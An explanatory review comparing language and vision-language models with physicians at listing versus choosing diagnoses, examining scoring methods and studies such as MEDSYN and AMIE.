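# Listing the right diagnosis and choosing it: language and vision-language models compared with physicians

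## Differential and final diagnosis, and how each is scored

A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually in order of likelihood. The final diagnosis is the one condition a clinician chooses after weighing the evidence. Making the list and choosing from it are different skills. Over the past few years, researchers have tested language models on both, often comparing them with physicians on the same cases.

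In several studies, models match or beat physicians at listing the right diagnosis, but studies disagree on whether models are weaker at listing it or at choosing it. *MEDSYN* (2026), a benchmark, found a much larger drop from listing to choosing in models than in human experts. PrIME-LLM found that listing was the weaker of the two, according to the summary in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026). Some of this disagreement comes from the models, but a good deal of it may come from scoring, because there are several ways to decide whether a diagnosis counts as correct, and they can rank the same models and physicians differently.

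### A patient with chest pain

A 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with sudden, severe chest pain that spreads to his back. The physician starts a list of possible diagnoses. A heart attack goes near the top because it is common and dangerous. A blood clot in the lung is possible. Aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, is also possible. It is much rarer but can kill within hours. Acid reflux and a strained muscle go on the list too, as they would for almost anyone with chest pain.

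The physician orders tests based on the list. An electrocardiogram and a blood test for troponin (a protein that leaks out of damaged heart muscle) are used to check for a heart attack, and a CT scan with contrast dye is used to check for a torn aorta (aortic dissection). If the electrocardiogram is unremarkable, the troponin stays normal on a repeat test, and the scan shows a tear, then heart attack drops down the list, dissection becomes the final diagnosis, and the physician calls a surgeon.

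If dissection had not been on the list, nobody would have ordered the scan to look for it. If it had been on the list but the physician had still settled on a heart attack, the patient would probably have received blood thinners, which are standard treatment for a heart attack but dangerous for someone with a torn aorta.

Riches, Panagioti and colleagues (2016), in *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, cite estimated diagnostic error rates of 10–15% in most areas of medicine. *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*, the protocol for a trial in emergency departments, cites earlier research in which misdiagnosis was most common when the physician had not considered the correct condition. These physicians tended to explain away evidence that didn't fit the diagnosis they had in mind.

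An unlikely diagnosis, such as dissection, also belongs on the list if missing it would be dangerous. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model*, counted these "cannot-miss" diagnoses separately in one experiment, on the grounds that a plain accuracy score doesn't reflect how much more some misses matter than others.

### Models, reader studies and puzzle cases

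A language model is a neural network that has learned the statistics of language from a very large body of text and answers a written prompt with more text. To get a differential diagnosis from one, a researcher enters a description of the patient and asks for, say, the ten most likely diagnoses. A vision-language model also accepts images, so it can take the scan or photograph itself. A text-only model needs expert-written findings, meaning a clinician's description of what the image or test shows.

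In a reader study, clinicians and a model (the "readers") diagnose the same cases, and researchers score them by the same rules. For example, *Comparative analysis of GPT-4-based ChatGPT's diagnostic performance with radiologists* scored both the differential (the list of possible diagnoses) and the final diagnosis, using the written findings from 150 brain scans of patients awaiting surgery. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, listed the right diagnosis in 94% of cases, while the five radiologists ranged from 73% to 89%. Its final diagnosis was right in 73% of cases, the same as one radiologist and lower than another, who reached 79%.

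The quality of the written findings also mattered, but mainly for the final diagnosis. GPT-4 chose the right diagnosis in 80% of cases when neuroradiologists described the findings and in 60% when general radiologists did. Its differential included the right diagnosis in 95% and 93% of cases, respectively.

Many of the best-known comparisons use clinicopathological conference cases. These are difficult real cases from conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) publishes as teaching exercises. A presenter describes the patient, an expert physician reasons from the history and early tests to a differential and a final diagnosis, and pathology results then establish the correct diagnosis. Researchers give the model or physician being tested only the text before the expert's reasoning.

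These cases make an attractive test because they are hard and their answers are known. But they are puzzles, as McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*. Each contains enough clues for a specialist to reason to the answer, and no patient arrives at a hospital with such a concise and complete write-up. Success on them is therefore weak evidence of performance in routine clinical practice.

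### What each score counts

Coverage is the share of cases in which the differential diagnosis contains the reference answer, the final diagnosis that the study treats as correct. For the man with chest pain, a list counts the same whether dissection is first or fifth. Riches and colleagues disliked the term "accuracy" for this measure and used the clumsy but fair "accurate diagnosis retrieval" instead.

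Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the reference answer is among the first k entries. Top-1 accuracy is the strictest version because only the first entry counts. If each list can have at most ten conditions, top-10 accuracy equals coverage.

There is a reasonable case for generous scoring. *MedReaMM* (2026), a benchmark of 625 cases, uses top-5 and top-10 scores because such a tool is mainly meant to give a clinician leads to check in a baffling case. Strict scoring can also penalize a physician with hindsight. A physician could defend ranking heart attack above dissection on the evidence available when the patient arrived, but a top-1 score of that ranking would mark the physician wrong because of a scan done later. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* would judge a list only on what was known at the time.

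Adding a diagnosis to the end of a list can raise coverage but never lower it, so scoring by coverage alone rewards longer lists. But a model that lists more diagnoses doesn't necessarily cover more cases. In *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, the older model GPT-3.5 produced about 30 different diagnoses per case over four runs and covered 48% of 75 Massachusetts General cases. GPT-4 produced about 15 and covered 68%.

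Chan, Xu and Lv (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge*, found something similar with DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China. Its lists averaged 11.9 entries and included the correct diagnosis in 48% of 100 NEJM cases, compared with 9.0 entries and 64% for GPT-4 on an earlier set of 70. The difference in models or in cases could account for the gap. Chan and colleagues suggest that the longer lists may be the reason, but that can't be right as it stands, because adding entries to a list doesn't remove the correct one.

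Researchers can control for length. Brodeur and colleagues capped every list at five diagnoses in their emergency-department experiment. In one check, McDuff and colleagues cut the model's list to the length of the physician's. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* took a different approach and also measured precision, the share of listed conditions that belong there, because a useful list has to leave out diseases of little relevance.

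**Lenient matching.** The rule for matching an entry to the reference answer can also be loose. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an exact score and an approximate one. For the approximate score, a broader code in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, counts as a match. For example, I23 (complications soon after a heart attack) matches I23.1 (one such complication, a hole between the heart's upper chambers). Any condition from a separate list of acceptable alternatives also counts, even though the patient didn't have it. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *H-DDx*, give partial credit based on how close the answer is to the reference diagnosis in the ICD-10 hierarchy. They object that top-k accuracy treats a closely related wrong diagnosis the same as an unrelated one.

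Judges disagree even when the scoring rule is clear. In *Evaluating ChatGPT-4's Accuracy in Identifying Final Diagnoses Within Differential Diagnoses*, GPT-4 judged the lists and agreed with physicians on 966 of 1,176 (82%), while two physicians agreed with each other on 89%. A difference of a few percentage points between studies with different judges is therefore weak evidence of a difference in diagnostic accuracy.

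**The Bond score.** This is a rating of how close a differential diagnosis comes to the reference answer. It goes back to Bond, Schwartz and colleagues (2012), in *Differential Diagnosis Generators*, who used it to compare four diagnostic programs on 20 cases. The best two averaged 3.45 out of 5. In the version that most language-model studies have borrowed, the scale runs from 0 to 5 and skips 1. (McDuff and colleagues use 1 where others use 0.) Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman (2023), in *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*, applied it to GPT-4's lists for 70 NEJM conference cases, and printed an example for each level:

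| Score | Meaning | Reference answer | What GPT-4 listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The exact diagnosis is there | Encephalitis due to Behçet disease | Neuro-Behçet disease, in first place |
| 4 | Something very close is there | Heart-muscle inflammation due to *Listeria* bacteria | Lyme carditis and several other kinds of heart inflammation |
| 3 | Something closely related, possibly helpful | *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae* infection | Skin infections due to other bacteria, some of them from animals |
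| 2 | Something related, unlikely to help | Inflammation related to cerebral amyloid angiopathy | Autoimmune encephalitis, inflamed brain vessels and others |
| 0 | Nothing close | Anti-MDA5 dermatomyositis, an autoimmune disease | Valley fever, lupus, sarcoidosis and others |

Unlike plain coverage, the scale gives credit for diagnoses close to the correct one. The order of the list doesn't affect the score. GPT-4 listed the exact diagnosis in 45 of the 70 cases and ranked it first in 27, so 18 lists earned full marks even though their first diagnosis was wrong.

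A list scored as "very close" can still lead to the wrong treatment. Ceftriaxone, a usual drug for Lyme disease of the heart, doesn't work against *Listeria*, so a physician who treated the top entry on the list that scored 4 could have given the wrong antibiotic.

The success rate also depends on which scores count as a success. GPT-4 succeeded in 64% of those 70 cases if only 5s count, and in 73% if 4s count too, which is the rule Brodeur and colleagues use. The ratings themselves are not very consistent. Kanjee's two scorers gave the same score to 46 of the 70 lists, and a third physician settled the rest.

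In a multiple-choice test, the examiner writes a list that includes the right diagnosis, and the reader picks from it. Coverage is therefore always 100%, and the score measures how well the reader picks the right diagnosis over the examiner's wrong options. Guessing inflates the score, because a blind guess among five options is right one time in five, and implausible wrong options make guessing easier.

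Litwin and Parente (2026), in *Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Compared to Human Readers*, gave a 2024 Anthropic model 20 NEJM case challenges in this format, with text and images. The model was right about half the time, significantly more often than people who had answered on the journal's website. Random guessing does not explain this result, because the model got the same nine cases right and the same ten wrong on every repeated run.

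**All-or-nothing list scoring.** Sometimes the reference answer is a set of conditions, and a reader gets credit only for listing all of them. Suppose the set for the man with chest pain has five conditions, and a reader has a 90% chance of including each one. If those chances are independent, the reader will list all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The rule favors thoroughness and gives a mediocre score to a reader who is fairly good at listing conditions.

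Guessing barely helps if wrong extra answers also lose the point. If they don't, a reader can get full marks by selecting every option, so it matters which version a study used. A short or obvious reference set also inflates the score. The viva voce benchmark, by contrast, counts naming any one of a patient's several correct diagnoses as a success, so percentages from the two rules are not comparable.

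### Coverage times selection rate

Most of these scores mix two abilities together. When the final answer is simply the first entry on the reader's own list, a small piece of arithmetic separates them. The selection rate is top-1 accuracy divided by coverage: of the cases where the right diagnosis was on the list, the share where it came first. It follows that

top-1 accuracy = coverage × selection rate.

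For GPT-4 on Kanjee's cases, coverage was 45/70 (64%) and the selection rate was 27/45 (60%), which multiply to 27/70 (39%).

The identity is trivial, but it helps prevent an easy mistake. Suppose two readers each diagnose the same 100 cases and are equally good at choosing, so each ranks the right diagnosis first in 60% of the cases where they listed it. Reader A thinks of more possible diagnoses than reader B.

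| | Right diagnosis listed | Selection rate | Right diagnosis first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 80 | 60% | 48 | 32 points |
| Reader B | 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 points |

Readers A and B choose equally well, but A gets 18 more patients right. A's gap between listing and choosing is also 12 percentage points larger, because the gap equals coverage × (1 − selection rate) and so grows with coverage at any fixed selection rate below 100%. A wide gap in points is therefore not, by itself, evidence of poor choosing. A would have to choose worse than B, with a selection rate below 37.5%, to end up with fewer correct final diagnoses.

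Short lists inflate the selection rate. A reader who names only one condition per case has a selection rate of 100%. In *Assessing ChatGPT 4.0's test performance and clinical diagnostic accuracy*, GPT-4 gave three diagnoses for each of 63 published cases. It listed the right one in 47 and ranked it first in 33 of those, a selection rate of 70%. The rate on Kanjee's cases was 60%, but the ten-point difference is not good evidence of better judgment, because the cases were different and Kanjee's lists were longer, averaging nine entries. If the order were random, the right diagnosis would come first a third of the time on a list of three that included it, and only a ninth of the time on a list of nine.

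When a study asks for the final diagnosis separately, or as a multiple-choice question, readers can correctly choose a condition they never listed. Dividing the final-diagnosis score by the differential score then gives a rough comparison, but not strictly a selection rate.

### Where list scoring came from

Brodeur and colleagues trace the practice of testing diagnostic machines on difficult written cases to a 1959 paper in *Science* by Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted. "Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis" used symbolic logic, probability and value theory to analyze how physicians reason. Ledley and Lusted argued for cases as the standard of evaluation, and the NEJM conferences became the usual benchmark. McDuff and colleagues cite the same paper for a warning, which still applies, that performance on conference cases is not a broad measure of a physician's competence.

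*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a program that could attempt diagnoses across all of internal medicine, using profiles of more than 500 diseases. The program gave each candidate disease points for the findings it explained, from 1 for a finding too common to be informative to 80 for one that settled the diagnosis. It subtracted points for expected findings that the patient lacked and for findings that the disease left unexplained.

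The program sorted the candidates by score, then picked out the rivals of the top candidate and tried to decide among those. It treated two diseases as rivals if together they explained no more than one of them did alone. Listing and choosing were separate stages in the code. On 19 NEJM conference cases, the program did about as well as the hospital's clinicians and worse than the expert discussants. Miller and colleagues judged it too unreliable for clinical use.

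*Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, NEJM, 1994) set the pattern for later tests. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases from actual patients, and the researchers entered the summaries into four commercial programs (DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR). Depending on the program, the correct diagnosis appeared on the list in 52% to 71% of cases. On average, only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses on a program's list were relevant.

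The programs also listed fewer than half of the conditions that the experts had thought reasonable, but each added about two per case that the experts had not considered and found relevant. Berner and colleagues advised that only physicians who could ignore the irrelevant output should use the programs. The physician would therefore choose the diagnosis, with the program helping only to list possibilities. In an editorial in the same issue, Jerome Kassirer gave computer-assisted diagnosis a grade of C.

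There was already some doubt about which score to report. In *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996) returned to a set of 105 cases and compared seven performance scores for each program. Coverage was still usually reported as the main result. Riches and colleagues pooled the literature in 2016 and found that the programs had an average coverage of 70% and no advantage over clinicians. They listed long, low-relevance output among the concerns.

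Language models have not outperformed older, dedicated diagnostic programs in every comparison. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, one such program listed the right diagnosis in 20 of 36 cases without laboratory results, while two general-purpose language models listed it in 15 and 14. With so few cases, that difference could easily be chance.

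## MEDSYN: models list more correct diagnoses than physicians but choose fewer

*MEDSYN* provides the clearest evidence that models list diagnoses well but choose among them badly. Boqi Chen, Jianing Qiu and six colleagues posted the paper in February 2026 and published it at a computational linguistics conference that July. They gave the same difficult cases to 18 vision-language models and two senior physicians. The best models listed the right diagnosis more often than the physicians did, but the physicians beat every model at picking it from four options.

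Chen and colleagues conclude that models are good at listing possible diagnoses but poor at combining different kinds of evidence into one answer. The main figure they report is the gap between the two scores. The physicians' higher score on the four-option questions is stronger evidence, but it depends on where the wrong options came from.

### The cases and the two tasks

Of the benchmark's 452 cases, 398 are in English, from the NEJM's case records, and 54 are in Chinese, from the *National Medical Journal of China*. On average, a case has about 8.4 images and four kinds of evidence. The images include CT and MRI scans, X-rays, microscope slides, photographs of the patient, and tables of laboratory results. A written summary gives the patient's history but leaves out any diagnoses or test results included in the original history. More than half of the English cases are in general internal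 medicine (132) or infectious diseases (85).

One patient is a six-month-old boy with two days of colicky abdominal pain, followed by heavy intestinal bleeding. His hemoglobin is 5.7 grams per deciliter, about half the lower limit of normal for his age.

The first task is to write a differential diagnosis. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scores the list against the reference answer on the Bond scale. A list that scores 4 or 5 counts as covering the diagnosis.

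The second task is a multiple-choice question. For the boy, the options are:

- intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next
- a duplication cyst of the small intestine that contains stomach lining
- a bleeding Meckel diverticulum, a pouch left over from fetal development
- an infection of the colon

The three wrong options come from a differential that GPT-5 wrote for the case. The prompt for selecting them begins by giving the model the role of an "adversarial exam-writer". Each wrong option must be plausible for the patient and should preferably involve the same organ system as the right diagnosis and differ from it only in subtle details. All four options should also be similar in length and wording, so that the phrasing doesn't give the answer away. The researchers then made the questions even harder through adversarial refinement, in which models look for easy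 ways to answer a question and rewrite it to remove them.

### The scores

These are the English results for the physicians and four leading models, with the images supplied as images:

| Reader | Coverage | Right choice from four options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two physicians | 77.13% | 72.11% | 5.02 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.92% | 64.57% | 20.35 points |
| o3 | 86.15% | 64.07% | 22.08 points |
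| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.60% | 62.81% | 17.79 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.55% | 60.45% | 28.10 points |

The gap averaged about 20 points across the models. Of these four models, GPT-5.2 had the highest coverage and the lowest score on the questions.

Physicians got 287 cases right on the questions, and Claude, the best model, got 257. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference is about 1 to 14 points. Chance in which cases were included in the benchmark is therefore unlikely to explain the physicians' lead, but a modest bias in the questions could. Gemini's 3.5-point lead over the physicians in coverage could easily be chance.

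Smaller open models did much worse. HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, chose the correct diagnosis in 38.69% of cases. Qwen2.5-VL, a general model of the same size, did so in 33.92%. Random guessing would be correct in 25% of cases.

Every model also wrote worse lists for the Chinese cases. GPT-5.2's average Bond score was 4.52 in English and 3.78 in Chinese. The two sets come from different journals, so the Chinese cases may be harder, or the models may be worse at Chinese. No physicians worked on the Chinese set, so physician scores can't help separate these explanations.

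Chen and colleagues argue that the models choose wrongly because they rely too heavily on the written history and weigh the same finding differently in an image than in text. They support this with experiments that removed the text, replaced images with expert-written findings, changed the prompt or retrained the model. Both the explanation and the experiments assume that the models have trouble choosing the right diagnosis, so the reliability of the comparison with physicians matters.

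### Two physicians, one answer

The two physicians were unpaid volunteers with 35 and 41 years of clinical experience, each board-certified in the country where they practice. They worked without internet access and began with two trial cases that didn't count. For each case, they typed all the diagnoses they found plausible, from most to least likely, and then clicked to reveal the four options. They could flag a case as ambiguous. The study recorded one answer per case, which both had agreed on.

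The study in effect has one human reader, a pair of very experienced physicians who can talk a case over. They will probably do better than a typical physician working alone, and each may think of diagnoses the other missed. This makes the models' lead in coverage more impressive, but it also makes it less certain that an average physician would beat the models on the questions.

The 398 cases give a fairly precise estimate of this pair's performance, but no estimate of how much physicians differ from one another. In the GPT-4 study of brain scans, the five radiologists' coverage varied by 16 points, about twice the pair's lead over Claude on the questions.

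Some of the conditions put the physicians at a disadvantage. They couldn't look anything up, and they had to read scans and microscope slides that most physicians would send to a radiologist or a pathologist. It was also a lot of work, since 398 cases at ten minutes each would take more than 66 hours.

Tired people also write shorter lists, and the instructions gave the physicians no target length. A model can list fifteen diagnoses about as easily as five, but a physician typing them can't. Because list length wasn't capped, we can't tell how much of the models' lead in coverage comes from better suggestions and how much from longer lists.

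The models or the physicians could also have seen some cases before, because the NEJM publishes them. In *MedReaMM*, which draws partly on the same journal, models did about as well on case reports from 2025 as on older ones. The researchers assumed the 2025 reports were too recent to be in the training data, so this is some evidence that prior exposure did not raise the models' scores.

### What the gap is made of

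The models' gaps are wider than the physicians' because the models list the correct diagnosis more often and choose it less often. Claude's gap is 20.4 points, 15.3 more than the physicians'. Its higher coverage accounts for 7.8 of those 15.3 points and its lower score on the questions for the other 7.5. GPT-5.2's gap is 23.1 points wider than the physicians', and the two causes again contribute almost equally.

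The two tasks also have different standards for a right answer. Suppose the boy with the bleeding has a duplication cyst. A list that includes a Meckel diverticulum but not the cyst might still score a 4 and count as covering the answer, because either one can bleed when misplaced stomach lining produces acid. But a reader who picks the Meckel diverticulum from the four options gets the question wrong. A reader who did both would appear to have listed the right diagnosis and then failed to choose it, despite giving the same diagnosis both times.

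**Guessing.** The usual correction for lucky guesses assumes that a reader either knows the answer or guesses blindly. If the reader knows a share *k* of the answers, then

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* = (accuracy − 25%)/75%.

This gives 62.8% for the physicians, 52.8% for Claude, 52.1% for o3, 50.4% for Gemini and 47.3% for GPT-5.2. The formula increases every difference by a third, so the order stays the same and the physicians' lead over Claude grows from 7.5 points to 10.

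The correction affects the gaps more. The physicians' gap between listing and choosing widens from 5 points to 14, and GPT-5.2's from 28 to 41, so the ratio of GPT-5.2's gap to the physicians' falls from 5.6 to 2.9. The question format therefore partly explains why the physicians' uncorrected gap was so small.

The formula is crude because few readers guess blindly. Someone who can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, and the formula gives too much credit for those guesses.

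There is some evidence that the correction for guessing is too generous to models in particular. In *CaseScope*, a benchmark of pathology cases with ten options per question, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked each question ten times with the options in a different order. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model than any in the table above, averaged 78.3% on 436 teaching cases. The equivalent correction for guessing would estimate that it knew the answer to 75.9% of them, but it was right in all ten orders on only 61.7%. Ten out of ten is a harsh standard, though, since a reader with a 95% chance of being right each time would meet it on only 60% of the questions.

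Seeing the options can also help physicians and models choose a correct diagnosis they didn't list. The physicians failed to list the correct diagnosis in about 91 cases and GPT-5.2 in about 46, so the physicians had about twice as many opportunities to benefit from seeing it.

Recognizing a diagnosis in a list can be much easier than recalling it. Zhang and colleagues assembled two sets of cases, and some diseases appear in only one of them. The four proprietary models they tested were 11.4 points worse at naming these diseases unprompted than at naming diseases found in both sets, but 4 points better at picking them from a list of ten. If physicians benefit similarly from seeing a list, their gap between listing and choosing the right diagnosis will look small even if they are no better than a model at weighing evidence.

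These objections apply to the gap, but they weaken the direct comparison on the questions much less. The physicians and models chose from the same options there, and the physicians got the most right.

### Where the wrong options came from

The questions may still have been harder for models than for people. Every wrong option came from GPT-5's own list of diagnoses for that patient. Language models learn from much the same text and may make many of the same mistakes, so wrong diagnoses from one model's list could easily mislead other models, while a physician might find some of them easy to dismiss. One way to test this would be to take the wrong options from physicians' lists, which already exist for each English case, and see whether the result changes.

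The refinement step could make this worse. It comes from *MicroVQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about microscope images in biology. In the original version, one model answers a question step by step and then describes the strategy it used. If it ruled out an option from general knowledge, without needing the image, a second model rewrites the options so that this strategy no longer works. The process repeats until the first model answers incorrectly or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

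Seven models scored between 76% and 82% before refinement and between 46% and 53% after it. GPT-4o, which had done most of the refining, had the largest drop, at 33 points. The scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, which had taken no part, fell by 28 and 29 points. Being used in the refining therefore added only about five points to a fall of nearly 30 that all the models shared.

Biologists scored 50.3% on the refined questions, slightly below the best model, but nobody measured human scores on the earlier versions, so we don't know how much refinement lowered them. Refinement doesn't bias the comparison between people and models if it lowers both scores equally, but if it lowers human scores by ten points less, that alone would be more than enough to produce the physicians' lead over Claude.

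Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied a related method, in which a model filters the easy questions out of an existing test. They tried 18 models as the filter on four language datasets. Stronger filters generally lowered all models' scores, with the largest drops for models built on the same base as the filter, and changed the ranking of the other models.

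The filtered tests also had a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed. This complicates the suspicion that adversarial questions favor people, because a person who reasonably disagrees with the reference answer also loses the point.

The scores in *MEDSYN* fit a small penalty of this kind. GPT-5 supplied the wrong options, and GPT-5.2, its closest relative among the four models, scored lowest on the questions. GPT-5 also judged the lists, and the researchers acknowledge that it may favor GPT-5.2 and o3. Using GPT-5 for both tasks could therefore have widened GPT-5.2's gap by lowering its score on the questions and raising its coverage.

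But this can't be the whole explanation. o3 is also an OpenAI model, and it did almost as well as Claude on the questions. Adding five points, the size of the penalty in *MicroVQA*, would raise GPT-5.2 to about 65%, still nearly seven points below the physicians. Claude and Gemini, which come from other companies, also scored below the physicians. A penalty that affected all models equally is harder to rule out, because it wouldn't show up in a comparison between models.

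A small experiment in *MedReaMM* had the opposite result. *MedReaMM* turned a set of gastrointestinal cases into 46 multiple-choice questions and took the wrong options from models' own errors, which seems likely to make the test harder for models. GPT-4.1 still got 47.83% right and Gemini 2.5 Flash 43.48%. Three gastroenterologists scored 10.87%, equivalent to 5 of the 46 questions.

There are several reasons for caution. Models and physicians both received expert-written descriptions of the images, so the models didn't have to read the images themselves. On 19 of the questions, a reader had to select every correct option to get the point. The gastroenterologists reported that many cases involved rare diseases or complications outside their own subspecialties. Their score is also suspiciously low, because blind guessing would have got about seven of the other 27 questions right if each had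 four options. The result shows that drawing the wrong options from models' mistakes doesn't guarantee that humans will outscore the models, but it isn't a credible measure of how well gastroenterologists diagnose.

Zhang and colleagues chose their wrong options from a structured catalog of diseases, without using a model, so as not to put any of the tested models at a disadvantage. Models still made the same sort of mistake. When the options included a classic look-alike of the right diagnosis, 33% to 45% of the proprietary models' wrong answers were that look-alike, compared with the roughly 15% expected if errors were spread evenly. Close alternatives can evidently mislead models, as they do people, even when no model picked them.

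### Choosing from their own lists

Chen and colleagues also ran a check that needs no written options. Each model named a final diagnosis from its own list, and GPT-5 scored that diagnosis against the reference answer. These are the average scores on the English cases for the same four models and for the open model with the best lists:

| Model | Differential | Final diagnosis | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
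| GPT-5.2 | 4.52 | 3.47 | 1.05 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 3.59 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.36 | 3.48 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.15 | 3.45 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-VL (32B) | 4.00 | 2.92 | 1.08 |

The researchers present this as another form of the same pattern. GPT-5.2 again has the largest fall of the four proprietary models, even though GPT-5's wrong options aren't used here. This suggests that those options weren't the only reason for GPT-5.2's wide gap.

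Some fall was bound to happen, however, because a list gets credit for its best entry. One diagnosis taken from the list can match the list's score but can't beat it. Physicians would show a fall too, but the study reports no physician result for this check, even though the physicians ranked their lists. GPT-5 could score the first entry on each physician's list, which would make the comparison free of both guessing and model-written options.

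The two columns also use slightly different scales. A list with nothing relevant on it scores 0, while an unrelated final diagnosis scores 1, so the real falls are somewhat larger than they look. The difference in scales probably explains why one of the smallest models, DeepSeek-VL2 with 3 billion parameters, appeared to improve from 1.78 to 1.83 when it chose from its own list.

*MedReaMM* measures the same gap more cleanly in its main results. Each model had to list ten diagnoses in order of likelihood, and the paper applied the same matching rule to the whole list and to its first entry. When the rule required an exact match of disease codes, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed the main diagnosis in 68.0% of cases and ranked it first in 51.5%. That 16.5-point gap is close to its 17.8-point gap on Chen's four-option questions, although the cases and the scoring differ. Claude Sonnet 4 listed the main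 diagnosis in 61.9% of cases and ranked it first in 42.4%.

Models therefore often list the correct diagnosis but fail to choose it, even without deliberate traps. Neither benchmark measures how often physicians would make the same error when ranking a list of the same length.

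## AMIE and twenty clinicians on 302 published cases

Physicians also list the right diagnosis and then fail to rank it first. In an older study, McDuff and colleagues at Google gave 302 NEJM conference cases to 20 physicians and to AMIE (the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a language model the company had adapted for diagnosis. AMIE listed the right diagnosis far more often than physicians working unaided. When the right diagnosis was on the list, both AMIE and the physicians ranked it first about half the time.

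*Nature* published the results in April 2025, including a second comparison in which the physicians revised their lists with help from either AMIE or ordinary search tools. They listed the right diagnosis more often with AMIE than with search, but were barely more likely to rank it first.

### Two lists per case

The cases date from 2013 to 2023. Just over half are in internal medicine (159), followed by neurology (42) and pediatrics (33). The physicians were all US internists, with a median of nine years' experience.

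The researchers sorted the twenty clinicians into ten pairs with similar experience and gave each pair about 30 cases. Both members of a pair read every case and listed three to ten diagnoses without help. One of them, chosen at random for each case, then revised their list using search engines and medical references. The other revised theirs by asking AMIE questions. Clinicians with AMIE could use search too, but did so in fewer than 5% of cases.

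AMIE also wrote its own list for each case when prompted for the ten most likely diagnoses. It received only the text of the patient's history, while the physicians also saw the images and tables of laboratory results from admission. The text sometimes described a scan or gave a laboratory value, so AMIE had some of that evidence. Any bias from this difference probably favored the physicians.

Nineteen specialists, who had read the full case including the answer, scored the lists without knowing where each came from. There were no multiple-choice options, so the question about who wrote the wrong answers in *MEDSYN* doesn't apply here. The reader's choice is the first diagnosis on the list.

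### Wider coverage, similar choosing

These are the results, with top-10 accuracy as coverage:

| Reader | Coverage | Right diagnosis first | Gap | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% | 29.9 points | 49% |
| Physicians, unaided | 33.6% | 15.9% | 17.7 points | 47% |
| Physicians with search | 44.5% | 24.3% | 20.2 points | 55% |
| Physicians with AMIE | 51.8% | 25.2% | 26.6 points | 49% |

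AMIE's gap between listing the right diagnosis and choosing it is 12 points wider than the unaided physicians' gap, entirely because AMIE lists the right diagnosis in more cases. When the right diagnosis is on the list, AMIE ranks it first slightly more often than the physicians do. If the physicians had listed it in 59.1% of cases, as AMIE did, and still ranked it first in 47% of those, their gap would have been 31 points, a little wider than AMIE's.

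The difference in selection rate is estimated imprecisely. If the lists are treated as independent samples, its 95% interval runs from about 8 points in the physicians' favor to 12 points in AMIE's. AMIE also listed the right diagnosis in many cases where the physicians did not. Those cases were presumably harder, so an equal selection rate may understate how well AMIE chooses from its list.

The physicians' coverage was lower than the 77% that the two physicians in *MEDSYN* achieved, but those two worked together, had about four times the experience, and got credit for near misses. Giving internists cases outside their field doesn't explain the low coverage. On the internal medicine cases alone, the unaided physicians covered 34.6% and AMIE covered 61.6%.

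Another possible explanation for AMIE's lead is that it had memorized some of the cases. In their 2023 preprint, McDuff and colleagues searched AMIE's training text for 512-character passages that also appeared in the case reports, and found at least one in 51 of the 302. On a set of 56 cases with no overlap, AMIE's coverage was slightly lower (55.4%) and its top-1 accuracy was higher (35.4%). If AMIE had relied on memorized answers, both scores should have been lower on these cases, so the result is weak evidence against memorization, but 56 cases are too few to settle the question.

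On the 70 cases that Kanjee and colleagues had used, AMIE's list also included the right diagnosis more often than GPT-4's, as judged by a language model. GPT-4 ranked the right diagnosis first slightly more often, but that difference could easily be chance.

### Cutting the lists to the same length

AMIE gave ten diagnoses per case and the unaided physicians gave a median of six, so some of AMIE's lead in coverage could have come from making more guesses. To check, McDuff and colleagues cut AMIE's list for each case to the number of diagnoses the physician had given. AMIE's coverage was then 59.4%, practically the same as with full lists.

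The rise is about one case and presumably comes from a difference in scoring that the paper doesn't explain. The last few entries on AMIE's lists contributed almost nothing, so list length doesn't account for the 25-point lead.

The check also makes the selection rates easier to compare, since the physicians' shorter lists would ordinarily favor them. Shortening AMIE's lists to the same length doesn't change the first entry and barely changes coverage, so AMIE's selection rate is still 49%.

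A list can include the right diagnosis and still be mostly junk. The specialists therefore wrote their own lists of five to ten diagnoses and used them as the standard for two more ratings. Appropriateness ran from 1 to 5. AMIE averaged 4.34, unaided physicians 3.74, physicians with search 3.80 and physicians with AMIE 4.06. (The paper also gives AMIE's average as 4.43, perhaps by swapping two digits, but AMIE comes first with either figure.)

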